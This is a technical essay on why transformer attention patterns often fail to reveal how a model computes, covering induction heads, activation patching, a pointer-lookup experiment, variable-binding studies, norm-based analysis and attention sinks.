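# When a correct model cannot be read from its attention patterns

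## Attention patterns, circuits and what it means to read one

A transformer is a neural network that takes in a sequence, usually text, and moves information between positions in it by a weighted averaging step called attention. Large language models such as GPT and Claude are transformers. Units called attention heads do the averaging. For each input, every head produces a table of weights, called its attention pattern, with one row for each position that receives information and one column for each position the information could come from. A picture of this table is called an attention map. The tables are easy to extract and often look meaningful, so researchers have long used them to work out how a model works.

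That practice sometimes fails. A model can give the right answer on every input tested while its attention patterns suggest no method, or a wrong one. Unreadable attention patterns are one small part of what *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls the "interpretability gap", the distance between what models do and what people understand of how they do it.

The hope that attention patterns would be readable is as old as the transformer. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced the architecture for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need*. They mentioned more interpretable models as a possible side benefit, and reported that many heads in their models seemed to follow the syntax and meaning of the sentence. By 2019, as Barez and colleagues recount, some researchers were visualising attention in BERT, an early language model from Google, while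 others disputed whether attention could explain a model's internals at all.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) called its embedding, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. A standard layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small feed-forward network that processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at each position into one score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Raising a token's logit makes that token a more probable continuation.

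Each part of a layer adds its result to the vector it receives instead of overwriting it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, therefore call the running vector at each position a residual stream. It is the sum of the original embedding and everything the layers so far have added. A layer "reads" from the stream by applying a matrix to it and "writes" to it by adding a vector. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones, while a single head often works in only 64 or 128. A head can therefore write information at a position in a form that one particular later head reads and most other heads do not. After a few layers, the vector at the word "Sally" can hold a lot of information unrelated to that word.

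### What one head computes

Write X for the table whose rows are the residual stream vectors, one row per position. A head has four learned matrices. W_Q turns each row of X into a query, W_K turns it into a key, W_V turns it into a value, and W_O maps the result back to the width of the residual stream. The head then computes

Q = X·W_Q and K = X·W_K

A = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)

output = A·X·W_V·W_O

The entry in row i and column j of QKᵀ is the dot product of the query at position i with the key at position j, which is large when the two vectors are long and point the same way. The d under the root is the number of components in a query or key, 64 in the original transformer. If those components were independent with variance 1, the dot product would have variance d. Vaswani and colleagues divided by √d because they suspected that large scores push the softmax into a region where training makes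 almost no progress.

The softmax exponentiates every score in a row and divides by the row's total, so scores of 3, 1 and 0 become weights of roughly 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. Before this step, models that generate text from left to right set the scores of later positions to minus infinity, which gives those positions a weight of zero. The resulting table A, in which each row sums to 1, is the attention pattern.

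In the last formula, A multiplies X from the left and mixes positions, while W_V·W_O multiplies X from the right and transforms each position's vector separately and in the same way. Elhage and colleagues call these two parts the QK circuit and the OV circuit. The QK circuit depends on the product W_Q·W_Kᵀ and determines where the head attends. The OV circuit is W_V·W_O and determines what the head writes from the positions it attends to.

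To show how separate the two halves of an attention head are, "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" proposes running a model twice. The first run records every attention pattern, and the second holds those patterns fixed. If the model has only attention layers and we ignore a normalisation step, the logits in the second run are a linear function of the input tokens.

A picture of A therefore shows the result of the QK circuit and nothing of the OV circuit, so two heads with identical pictures can write entirely different things. The picture also doesn't show why a head attends where it does, because the scores come from matching query and key vectors, which it leaves out. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) says the field still lacks tools to understand why a model attends to a particular token.

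### The induction head

Suppose a text contains token A followed by B, and A appears again later ([A][B]…[A]). B is a sensible guess for the next token. Elhage and colleagues found pairs of heads that make this prediction in two-layer attention-only transformers, and they named the later head in each pair an induction head.

The sequence "Aunt Sally waved Aunt", preceded by a start-of-text marker, is enough to illustrate the steps. The table shows an idealised model in which each head puts nearly all its attention weight on one position.

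| Position | Token | Layer-1 head attends to | What the stream holds after layer 1 | Layer-2 head attends to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | start marker | itself | start marker | itself |
| 1 | Aunt | start marker (0) | Aunt, preceded by the start marker | start marker (0) |
| 2 | Sally | Aunt (1) | Sally, preceded by Aunt | start marker (0) |
| 3 | waved | Sally (2) | waved, preceded by Sally | start marker (0) |
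| 4 | Aunt | waved (3) | Aunt, preceded by waved | Sally (2) |

The layer-1 head is a previous-token head. At every position, it attends one step back and writes that token's identity into the stream as a label. At position 4, the layer-2 head forms a query from the current token, "Aunt". Its QK circuit gives a high score to any key labeled "preceded by Aunt". Position 2 has that label, so the head attends there, and its OV circuit copies "Sally", which raises that token's logit. At the other positions, the current token has no earlier copy, so the head attends to the start marker and contributes nothing.

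The same thing in symbols: write e(·) for a token's embedding and put a prime on the matrices of the layer-1 head. Leaving out position information, the stream at position 2 is e(Sally) + e(Aunt)·W_V′·W_O′. The score from position 4 to position 2 then contains the term

e(Aunt) · W_Q·W_Kᵀ · (W_V′·W_O′)ᵀ · e(Aunt)ᵀ

which has "Aunt" at both ends. If the matrices in the middle make this term large whenever the two end tokens are the same, and small otherwise, the head matches repeated tokens whatever they happen to be. Elhage and colleagues call the arrangement K-composition, since the output of one head feeds the keys of another. A one-layer model cannot do it. There the key at position 2 would depend on "Sally" and its position only, with no trace of the "Aunt" before it.

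In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Chris Olah restated the mechanism in terms of features, which are directions in a model's activations that represent recognisable properties of the input. For a feature X, the previous-token head writes "the previous token was X". The induction head's QK circuit matches X at the query with "preceded by X" at the key, and its OV circuit turns X into "say X".

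An induction head has one of the most legible attention patterns, meaning that a person can correctly infer the head's computation from it. On a passage that repeats, the attention weights form a diagonal stripe, with each token attending to the one that followed its earlier copy. Someone who has never seen the model's parameters can guess from the stripe that the head predicts repetition. According to Elhage and colleagues, this reading explains the model's behaviour on a fair number of tokens. Such successes are a large part of why people read circuits from patterns.

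Even here, reading the patterns explains only half of the circuit. The previous-token head attends one token back on every text, and its pattern doesn't show that another head depends on the labels it leaves. Elhage and colleagues make this point, and offer induction heads as a case where patterns both inform and mislead. They later corrected their account of composition in the two-layer model because a software bug had hidden some of the connections. Two of the induction heads turned out to rely also on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

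*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines induction heads in larger models by their behaviour, because the weights of these models are harder to analyse. On a repeated sequence of random tokens, an induction head attends to the token that followed the current one earlier (prefix matching) and raises that token's logit (copying). Work on newer models has found other kinds of induction head. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) describes heads that copy whole words rather than single tokens. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) reports a head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that works on rhyme. It attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream" and copies the line break.

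### Function, algorithm and role

Anyone who concludes from the diagonal stripe that they know how the model continues repeated text is making three claims, which need different evidence.

- Function: the model computes f on some stated set of inputs. Here f returns the token that came after the earlier copy of the current one. The evidence is the model's outputs, and what happens inside is irrelevant.
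- Algorithm: the model computes f by algorithm g, which has particular intermediate results. Here g labels each token with its predecessor, finds the label that matches the current token, and copies the token carrying that label. Evidence has to come from inside the model. The most telling kind is to change an intermediate result and check whether the output changes as g predicts.
- Role: head h performs step s of g. This calls for observations of that particular head: where it attends, what it writes, and what becomes of the later steps when someone alters its output and leaves everything else alone.

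An attention pattern is mostly evidence about a head's role, and it can refute a claim about that role more easily than establish it. If a head never attends to the token after an earlier copy of the current token, it is not doing the matching step. But even if it does attend there, it may still write something useless, because the copying happens in the OV circuit.

Induction also shows how the function can stay fixed while the algorithm changes. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) sets the mechanism above beside another one, Q-composition. In that version the layer-1 head attends from the second "Aunt" to the first and writes down the position of the first. The layer-2 head uses this to build a query for the position one step further on, and lands on "Sally" as before. The layer-2 pattern on this sequence is the same under both mechanisms, so it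 cannot tell them apart. (This route needs position information in the residual stream, and models with rotary position encoding, a common scheme, do not put it there.)

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, make a related distinction between the "what" of an explanation, its algorithm, and the "where", the parts of the network that carry it out. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network learned to do this perfectly. They then enumerated the possible explanations. Many different subnetworks reproduced XOR on their own. Two candidate algorithms got a perfect score on a causal test, which changes a variable in the algorithm, makes the corresponding change in the neurons, and compares the outputs. Each algorithm also matched more than one part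 of the network.

The experiment shows that a network's algorithm cannot be inferred from the function it computes, even when that function is known with certainty. It does not estimate how often real models are ambiguous in this way, because the networks it used have no attention heads and nobody can enumerate the explanations for a large transformer.

### Interventions, and opacity relative to a method

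Most of the causal evidence about heads comes from two interventions. One is ablation, which replaces a component's output with zero or an uninformative value, such as its average, and lets the rest of the model run on. If the behaviour gets worse, the component was contributing to it under those conditions.

Activation patching replaces an activation in one run of the model with the activation from the same place in a run on a different input. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains that copying an activation from a run where the behaviour occurs into one where it does not tests whether the activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying in the other direction tests whether the activation is necessary.

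If we change the first word of the input to the idealised model above, so that it reads "Miss Sally waved Aunt", the label at position 2 becomes "preceded by Miss", the final "Aunt" matches no label, and the model no longer predicts "Sally". Patching in the layer-1 head's output at position 2 from the original run restores both the label "preceded by Aunt" and the prediction. The head's attention pattern is the same in both runs, with each position attending to the one before it. This single patch therefore shows what the head does for the prediction, which nobody could discover from its attention pattern alone.

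For this reason, "opaque" must be defined relative to a method of reading. A model is opaque to a method when a competent person cannot correctly infer the model's computation from what the method delivers. The same model can be opaque to attention patterns but not to interventions. Kadem and Zheng (2026) make a similar distinction in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, where looking at patterns yields hypotheses and intervening on heads tests them.

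There are also examples in trained models. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a text about an Aunt Sally, which the model completed with "Sally". They already knew that the model had attended to the earlier "Sally", but did not consider this a useful explanation because it didn't show why the model attended there and not elsewhere.

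Luger and colleagues found a head in the same model that was harder to explain. It attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase, and the two words themselves don't explain why. When they broke the attention score down into contributions from pairs of features, the largest came from an Ivory Coast feature at the query and a Zambian feature at the key. An earlier head had copied the Zambian feature to "a" from the name of a Zambian nonprofit earlier in the text. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" cut the attention weight from 0.87 to 0.08. The researchers still consider the head only partly understood.

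Access to every number in a model does not make the model readable. Elhage and colleagues could rewrite their one-layer transformers exactly as tables of how each token affects every other token, but with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, one head's OV table has some 2.5 billion entries, too many for a person to read through.

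## What input-output tests prove, shown on a small lookup model

A model can pass every test of its outputs even when its attention patterns don't show how it works. Alex Towell built a small example in June 2026 and described it in two blog posts, *Attention Is a Learned Pointer Dereference* and *Attention Weight Is Not Information Flow*. Towell trained transformers to look up one bit in a memory. The attention patterns show the lookup plainly when the memory is small but mostly don't when it is larger, although the model still returns the right bit about 99.5% of the time.

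This is an unreviewed account by one author. The posts omit the size of the memory, the number of inputs tested and the number of models trained. Towell refers readers to chapters 6 and 7 of a 112-page monograph, *Inductive Biases in Neural Networks*, for the code and the full write-up. The monograph accompanies a neural network library in pure Python.

### The task, and how two layers solve it

The input is a string of memory bits followed by an address, and the correct output is the memory bit at that address. If the memory is 0110 and the address is 10 (binary for 2), the answer is 1, because cell 2 holds a 1 when counting from zero. Programmers call this dereferencing a pointer. Zhang, Raghu and colleagues (2021) built an earlier benchmark, Pointer Value Retrieval, in which one part of the input also points to another, to test whether neural networks reason or only memorise.

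One attention layer has trouble with this task. The model produces its answer at the final position, where the first-layer query depends only on that position's token. The address takes up several tokens, so the query doesn't contain the whole address and the head can't pick out the right cell.

Two layers can perform the lookup. In the first layer, heads at the final position attend to the address bits and copy them into the residual stream there. In the second layer, a head builds its query from the complete address, attends to the matching cell and copies its bit.

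The matching step is easy to write down for an idealised head. Code each bit of the address, and each bit of a cell's own number, as +1 or −1. Multiply the two codes bit by bit, add up the products, and multiply the sum by a constant β that sets how sharply the head attends. For the address 10 and β = 2, the softmax gives these weights:

| Cell | Bit stored | Score | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|
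| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0.02 |
| 01 | 1 | −4 | under 0.001 |
| 10 | 1 | 4 | 0.96 |
| 11 | 0 | 0 | 0.02 |

In the trained model with a small memory, according to Towell, the relevant head at the output position put almost all its weight on the addressed cell. The attention maps showed one layer gathering the address and the next fetching the bit, so a reader could correctly infer the method from them.

### Whether one layer could do it after all

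Towell calls the failure of a single layer structural rather than a matter of capacity. That is right for a head that must do the lookup in one step, but too strong for one-layer transformers in general. A layer with one head for every input bit could copy the entire memory and address to the final position, and a large enough MLP could then select the right bit.

*One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) gives a short argument for how large one layer has to be. Its theorem is about induction, but the proof uses the pointer task. Suppose Alice knows the memory, Bob knows the address, and Bob has to name the addressed bit after one message from Alice. She doesn't know which bit he needs, so her message must contain at least as many bits as the memory.

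Now suppose a one-layer transformer solves the task. The final query contains at most one bit of the address, so Alice can work out how strongly each head attends to each memory cell for both values of that bit. For each head, she sends Bob the weighted average of what the head copies from the memory, and the total weight. Bob adds the address tokens' contribution to get the model's output. The length of Alice's message is proportional to h·m·p, where h is the number of heads, m the length of the vectors and p the number of bits used to store each number. So h·m·p must grow at least in proportion to the size of the memory. Two layers can solve induction with a fixed number of heads, vectors of fixed length, and precision that grows only with the logarithm of the input length.

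At toy sizes, this bound rules out very little. Four heads with 32-component vectors and 16-bit numbers give h·m·p = 2,048 bits, far more than a 64-bit memory holds.

The argument also depends on the address taking up several tokens. In *Separations in the Representational Capabilities of Transformers and Recurrent Architectures*, Bhattamishra, Hahn and colleagues (2024) prove that one layer can do the lookup if the whole address is a single token, using vectors whose length grows only with the logarithm of the memory size. The final query then contains the full address from the start.

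*The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (Rajaraman, Sundaram and Tesfaye, 2026) shows that one attention layer with no MLP can compute any function of n bits if it has 2ⁿ heads. The function is written as a sum of products of input bits, and the layer uses one head per product. With two memory cells x₀ and x₁ and a one-bit address a, the lookup is x₀ − a·x₀ + a·x₁, which takes three heads. Each further address bit doubles the memory and triples the number of products, so 64 cells would take 729 heads.

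They also prove that such a layer with k heads cannot compute the parity of k + 1 bits (whether the number of 1s is odd), however long its vectors or precise its numbers. One layer therefore has limits that depend on its number of heads.

### A larger memory

When Towell increased the memory to a certain size, the two-layer model could no longer learn the task and stayed slightly above chance. Making the model wider or training it longer did not help. The model learned the task when Towell added a third layer and kept the width and training budget the same.

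Towell's explanation is that a larger memory requires a sharper and more fully assembled query than two layers can build. The idealised head above gives a way to check this. With k address bits there are 2ᵏ cells, and every bit in which a cell's number differs from the address lowers its score by 2β. The weight on the right cell is then

1 / (1 + e^(−2β))ᵏ

At β = 1, the weight on the right cell is 0.78 with 4 cells, 0.47 with 64 and 0.28 with 1,024. A larger memory therefore needs a sharper query, but β grows much more slowly than the memory. Putting half the weight on the right cell takes β = 1.05 with 64 cells and β = 1.67 with about a million. This scheme doesn't need a third layer at any memory size.

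It is therefore more likely that two layers could represent the solution but training failed to find it. Towell describes the result as being about when a solution is "reachable", which is consistent with this reading. The monograph treats what an architecture permits and what training finds as separate questions.

The three-layer model's attention was much harder to read. For most addresses, the final query barely concentrated on the correct cell. Towell compares a two-layer model with a small memory and a three-layer model with a larger one, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the memory from the effect of the extra layer. (Whether size makes models harder to read in general is a wider question.)

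### The flip test

To test whether the larger model used the addressed cell, Towell flipped one memory bit at a time and watched the output. The output followed the new value about 99.5% of the time when the flipped bit was the addressed one, and changed about 0.5% of the time when it was any other bit. Towell concludes that the model reads "exactly the addressed cell and nothing else" and calls this "airtight".

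The numbers are good evidence, though not proof, that the model computes the lookup on most inputs like those tested. If the memory bits are random, an input with one bit flipped is just another random input. After the addressed bit is flipped, the output therefore matches the new value exactly as often as the model is right on ordinary inputs, so the 99.5% is the model's accuracy. The 0.5%, which is how often flipping an unaddressed bit changes the output, adds little to that. Such a flip leaves the correct answer unchanged, so the output can change only if the model is wrong before or after the flip. A model that errs on 0.5% of inputs could not show a rate above 1%.

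Flipping is more useful when the test inputs have a pattern. If 90% of the memory bits were 0, a model that always answered 0 would be right 90% of the time. The flip test would expose it because its output would never change.

The claim that the model reads "nothing else" also looks weaker when we count cells. A rate of 0.5% applies to each irrelevant cell separately, so with n cells, an input has on average 0.005 × (n − 1) irrelevant cells that would change the output if flipped. If n were 64 (chosen only for illustration), that would be about 0.3 cells per input.

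We can't tell from the published average how many inputs have this problem, because very different models would produce the same figure. If the stray cells never occurred together, almost a third of inputs would have one. If each cell behaved independently, about 27% of inputs would have at least one. If the stray cells all occurred together, every irrelevant cell would matter on 0.5% of inputs and none would matter on the rest.

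The same is true of the errors. If the model made all its mistakes at one address out of 64, it would be wrong 32% of the time there and still have an overall accuracy of 99.5%. Reporting the result separately for each address would show whether this happened. The number of trials matters too, since five failures in 1,000 flips would be compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from about 0.2% to 1.2%.

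### Untested inputs and unknown algorithms

If the memory is small enough, testing can cover every input. Eight cells and a three-bit address allow 2,048 inputs, and a model that gets all of them right computes the lookup function, with no statistics needed. With 64 cells there are 2⁷⁰ inputs, and checking them all at a billion per second would take about 37,000 years.

Anyone testing a larger model has to use a sample, and a sample supports a conclusion about inputs drawn in the same way. It is weak evidence about inputs that the sampling method rarely or never produces, such as a memory in which every bit but one is the same. An error rate of one in a million would probably not show up in 10,000 tests. A memory longer than any in the training data is a different kind of input, and models often fail on longer inputs.

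Even testing every input would not show which algorithm the model uses, as with the XOR networks described earlier. The two-layer model in the table and a one-layer model with 729 heads could give the same output on every input while using different algorithms.

### Following the bit through the larger model

Towell used activation patching to study how the larger model worked inside. Towell ran the model on the original input and on the same input with the addressed bit flipped. Towell then copied the residual stream from the original run into the flipped run, at one layer and one position at a time, and checked whether this restored the original answer.

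The places where it did come back formed a clear path across the layers, along which the bit's value moved from the addressed cell toward the position where the model gives its answer. The attention maps did not show this movement.

Both ends of such a path are known in advance. Before the first layer, the two runs differ only at the addressed cell, so restoring that position must restore the answer. After the last layer, only the final position affects the output. Patching can therefore reveal only the route in between. The per-layer trace is in chapter 7 of the monograph.

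The experiment also tracks only the content of the cell. Both runs use the same address, so everything the model computes from the address alone is also the same, and patching between the runs can't show how the model finds the right cell. To test that, one would keep the memory fixed and change the address.

Towell started with two neater ideas, that a particular layer refines a lookup begun by earlier layers and that each head handles its own share of the memory addresses, but reports that the data refuted both. Towell's remaining explanation is that the extra depth lets the model assemble the query in several stages, and that the lookup itself is distributed. The patching described in the post didn't vary the address, so the evidence for staged assembly must come from elsewhere.

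Reporting the failed hypotheses makes the account more credible. It also shows how little the outputs narrowed down the explanation, because a model whose heads split the addresses between them could also have passed the flip test.

### Chains of references in small programs

A better documented study of a similar task supports the general picture. In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) trained a transformer on short programs, each with sixteen assignments followed by a query for one variable's value. If the program contains b = 8, q = b and z = q, and the query is for z, the model has to follow the chain from z to q to b and answer 8. Chains are one to four steps ("hops") long, and other chains in the program serve as distractors.

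The model has 12 layers with 8 heads each and 37.8 million parameters. It learned from 450,000 programs and got more than 99.9% of 49,000 unseen ones right.

In earlier versions of Wu and colleagues' dataset, models found shortcuts, such as giving the value at the end of the longest chain. A high score would therefore not have shown that a model was binding variables. To prevent this, the researchers added long distractor chains to the programs and balanced the number of hops.

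The task still allowed a shortcut. For the first 800 training steps, the model guessed digits and was right about 12% of the time. Its accuracy then jumped to 56% when it began answering with the number on line 1 or line 2, which often works because long chains tend to start near the top. It learned to follow chains only later. All six training runs, each from a different random start, went through these phases.

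To see what the finished model did, the researchers changed the digit at the start of the chain and copied activations from the changed run into the original one. An intervention succeeded if the model answered with the new digit. The researchers found that in programs of two or more hops with the answer on line 1, the digit went straight to the final position at layer 1. In most other programs, it moved step by step along the right-hand sides of the assignments in the chain.

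They then repeated the experiment on single heads, using only programs whose answer came after line 2. Writing 6.5 for head 5 in layer 6, they found these heads:

| Step | Heads with the main effect |
|---|---|
| First hop | 6.5, and to a lesser extent 7.7 |
| Second and third hops | 7.2, 8.3 and 9.4 |
| Transfer to the output position | 11.2, 11.3 and 11.7 |

Head 8.3 works on both the second and third hops, which Wu and colleagues take as a sign that the model represents the hops in similar ways.

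The model's use of two methods was not apparent from its test score of 99.9%. Behavioural tests could detect signs of it only on unfamiliar programs. On programs much shorter or longer than those in training, accuracy fell sharply if the answer was on line 1 and stayed high otherwise. The chain-following method also worked for up to 13 hops, compared with four in training.

Wu and colleagues went further than Towell in showing how the model finds the right place. They identified 10 directions in the residual stream that predict the number on a line and 26 that predict the variable's name. Swapping only the number directions between programs succeeded 92.17% of the time, and swapping only the name directions succeeded 87.08% of the time. These swaps are causal evidence about the values the model carries and, in the case of the name directions, about the labels it uses for matching.

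The researchers also trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to read the value of every variable from the same model after each line. The best probe got 30.87% of the assigned variables right and the complete list right only 8.90% of the time. The model evidently doesn't keep a full list of variables in a form that a linear probe can read at the end of a line, even though researchers can use interventions to follow the one value that matters.

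The interventions also had gaps. In four-hop programs, the signal disappeared after the second assignment in the chain. The model still answers more than 99.6% of these programs correctly, since they make up a quarter of the test set and the overall error rate is below 0.1%. The number must therefore still reach the output. Wu and colleagues link the weaker signals on long chains to the difficulty of tracking them, but that is hard to reconcile with such high accuracy. Several positions may instead hold the number at once, so that replacing it at one position leaves the other copies in place. Replacing it at several positions together would test this.

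## Why attention weight does not measure information moved

In Towell's larger lookup model, the addressed bit travelled along a path that the attention maps did not show. This can happen in any transformer, because an attention weight is only one of the factors that determine how much information a head moves from one position to another.

### Weight times value

A head's output, A·X·W_V·W_O, is a sum with one term per position. Write f(x_j) for the residual stream vector at position j after W_V and W_O have transformed it. At position i, the head then adds

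A_i1·f(x_1) + A_i2·f(x_2) + … + A_in·f(x_n)

Position j contributes A_ij·f(x_j). The length (or norm) of this contribution is the attention weight multiplied by the length of f(x_j), and the attention map shows only the weight. Suppose a head attends to three positions:

| Position | Attention weight | Length of f(x) | Length of contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.045 |
| 2 | 0.08 | 5 | 0.40 |
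| 3 | 0.02 | 1 | 0.02 |

On an attention map, position 1 would look like almost the only source. In fact, position 2 contributes nearly nine times as much.

Even the lengths don't settle the matter, because contributions are vectors and can cancel. If a head puts a weight of 0.08 on each of two positions, and their transformed vectors have length 5 and point in opposite directions, each contributes 0.40 and together they contribute nothing. A later component may also ignore what the head wrote, because the matrix it reads with can map the direction of the contribution to zero. (This is one reason why a pattern can change without changing the output.)

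A large contribution may not carry information either. A head that adds the same long vector on every input changes the residual stream greatly but moves no information about the input.

### Norm-based analysis

In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) proposed measuring the length of each contribution instead of its attention weight, and called this norm-based analysis. They tried it on BERT-base, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, using 992 passages from Wikipedia.

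BERT's input contains a special token, [SEP], after each paragraph. Kevin Clark and colleagues reported in 2019 that attention heads put very large weights on [SEP], but changing those weights did not affect BERT's predictions. They suggested that a head attends to [SEP] when it has nothing to add, and called this a "no-op" (no operation).

Kobayashi and colleagues found the same large weights on special tokens and punctuation, but those tokens' contributions were generally small. For [SEP], the rank correlation between the weight and the length of f(x) was −0.69, so heads that gave it more weight tended to produce a shorter f(x) from it. The correlation was −0.34 for [CLS], −0.25 for commas and periods, and −0.06 for all other tokens.

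In an average head, the lengths varied by about 22% around their mean, so among ordinary words a much larger weight usually meant a larger contribution. In the most variable head, the lengths ranged from 0.96 to 12.66. The attention maps were most misleading at special tokens and punctuation.

The analysis also showed that rarer words had longer transformed vectors. The rank correlation between a word's frequency rank and the length of f(x) was 0.75, while the correlation between frequency rank and attention weight was only 0.06. BERT reduced the contribution of common words through the values and hardly at all through the attention weights. When the researchers excluded special tokens and punctuation, the two correlations were 0.69 and 0.28.

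They also tested a German-to-English translation model. Earlier researchers had used attention weights to match German words with English ones, but the results were noisy. The lengths of the contributions gave more accurate matches.

Norm-based analysis measures each contribution separately, so it can't detect two that cancel each other. (When Kobayashi and colleagues write of weights and norms "cancelling", they mean that a large weight multiplies a short vector.) It also doesn't show whether a later component uses a contribution, or whether the contribution would be the same on any other text.

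The 2020 analysis also did not compare a head's output with what was already in the residual stream. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues added the residual connection and the normalisation step in their follow-up, *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (2021). They then found that mixing between tokens affected the model's internal representations less than researchers had assumed. A head's contribution can therefore be large compared with those of other positions but small compared with the vector it is added to.

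### Why a head needs somewhere to put its weight

Models that generate text show an even stronger imbalance, usually at the first token. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, reports that the first token receives the largest weight in 98% of heads in Llama and other widely used language models. Researchers call a position that draws this much attention regardless of its content an attention sink. It appears as a vertical stripe on an attention map.

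*It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) reports attention weights for Llama-2-7B, a 2023 model, on text without a start marker. The average weight on the first token was above 0.3 in 93% of heads and above 0.5 in 88%. Almost no heads passed either threshold at position 15.

The usual explanation begins with the softmax, which makes the weights in each row sum to 1. When nothing in a text repeats, an induction head has nothing to copy, but it must still distribute all of its weight. Spreading the weight evenly would add an average of unrelated vectors to the residual stream, while putting it on a position where f(x) is close to zero adds almost nothing.

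The head can be idle at one position and still act at the next if there is something to copy. Suppose the sink has a score of 8 and 31 other positions each have a score of 0. The softmax then gives the sink a weight of 0.99. If one of the other positions matches the next query and its score rises to 13, that position gets 0.99 and the sink gets less than 0.01.

*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) describes a head in Llama-2-7B, first documented in 2024, that switches in this way. Its attention patterns are varied on computer code, but on Wikipedia articles it attends almost entirely to the first position.

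### What the value at a sink must look like

Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, prove that a head cannot be idle and strongly concentrated unless the vector at the sink is short. Suppose the head puts a weight of at least 1 − ε on the sink, and its output is never longer than δ. If the longest transformed vector at any position has length V, the one at the sink has a length of at most

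(δ + εV) / (1 − ε)

The proof has two steps. First, the other positions have a total weight of at most ε, so their combined contribution has length at most εV. Second, the sink's contribution is at least 1 − ε times as long as its vector, and it can be longer than the head's output by at most εV, because the other positions can cancel no more than that.

With V = 5 and δ = 0.05, a sink that receives 99% of the weight must have a vector no longer than about 0.10. At 50% of the weight, the bound is 5.1, which rules out nothing because no vector is longer than 5. The lemma is therefore useful only for strongly concentrated heads, where a long vector at the sink is enough to show that the head is not idle.

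Fesser and colleagues also trained a single head on sequences of 32 random vectors. At some positions the head had to leave the residual stream unchanged, and at others it had to write an update that reduced the vector there to zero. The researchers provided a spare token at position 0 for the head to use as a sink.

At positions that needed no update, the trained head put 99.29% of its weight on the spare token, compared with 1.22% at other positions. The spare token's transformed vector had a length of 0.063, while those of ordinary tokens averaged 7.872. Weight times length is therefore about 0.06 for the spare token, and the remaining 0.71% of the weight, on ordinary tokens, could contribute almost as much.

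When the researchers set the value at the sink to zero, the head's error stayed at 0.019. When they replaced that value with an ordinary token's value and left the attention weights unchanged, the error rose to 0.500. The head's large weight on the sink could move a lot of content, but the sink's value normally contained almost none. Removing the sink and sharing its weight among the other positions raised the error to 0.144, because the head then mixed in ordinary values.

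*Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) reports a similar test on two trained language models. Setting the first token's value to zero in every head caused only a negligible drop in performance. This is good evidence that the first token's value matters little overall in those models, but a few heads may still use it for something the benchmarks didn't measure.

### Sinks that carry something

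Other sinks have value vectors of ordinary length. Fesser and colleagues call these broadcast sinks, because the head copies the same vector from one position to many others. They look just like no-op sinks on an attention map.

Researchers trained a two-layer transformer to select one token from each sequence and add a rotated copy of it to every position. On average, the head in layer 1 put 93% of its attention weight on the selected token, and the head in layer 2 put 97%. From an attention map, both heads would appear to be sending the token's content to the other positions.

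The researchers tested this by swapping in the value of the selected token from a different sequence. In layer 2, the output at every position changed almost exactly as it would have if the new token had been selected. The cosine similarity between the actual and expected changes was 0.94, where 1 means the same direction. In layer 1, it was 0.16.

The model still depended on the layer-1 head. Setting the value that head took from the selected token to zero raised the model's error from 0.05 to 4.37, a larger increase than the same change caused in layer 2. Two heads with nearly the same weight on the same token therefore had different functions, and only one carried the content the task required.

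Fesser and colleagues then examined DINOv2-G, a large vision transformer. Its sinks fell into two groups. Those in the early and middle layers mostly had value vectors less than a fifth of the usual length. Those in deeper layers had value vectors of normal length, and their heads added nearly the same vector, up to scale, at every position. Setting the sinks' value vectors to zero made little difference for the first group and a large difference for the second.

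Replacing a broadcast sink's value with one from another image had a much smaller effect than replacing it with an ordinary value, so much of what these heads add is the same for every image. The model depends on this contribution even though it carries little information about the image.

*On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) argues that sinks also carry useful information in models that process audio and video. When the researchers zeroed the largest component of the sink's key, most of the attention to the sink disappeared and accuracy fell on two benchmarks. This is weak evidence for the claim, because removing a no-op sink would also lower accuracy by forcing heads to mix in other values, as in the single-head experiment. A more relevant finding is that rotating the heads' outputs toward the sink's value improved performance, which suggests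 that the value's direction is useful even though the value is very short.

### Limiting how much positions mix

Another explanation is that sinks protect the model as a whole from over-mixing. Attention averages vectors from different positions, and after many layers the vectors can become too similar to tell apart. A sink reduces this averaging by taking weight away from the other positions.

This is compatible with the no-op account, since a head that adds nothing also does not mix information between positions. Even a broadcast sink need not make positions more alike. Fesser and colleagues prove that if every position receives exactly the same vector, the differences between positions do not change.

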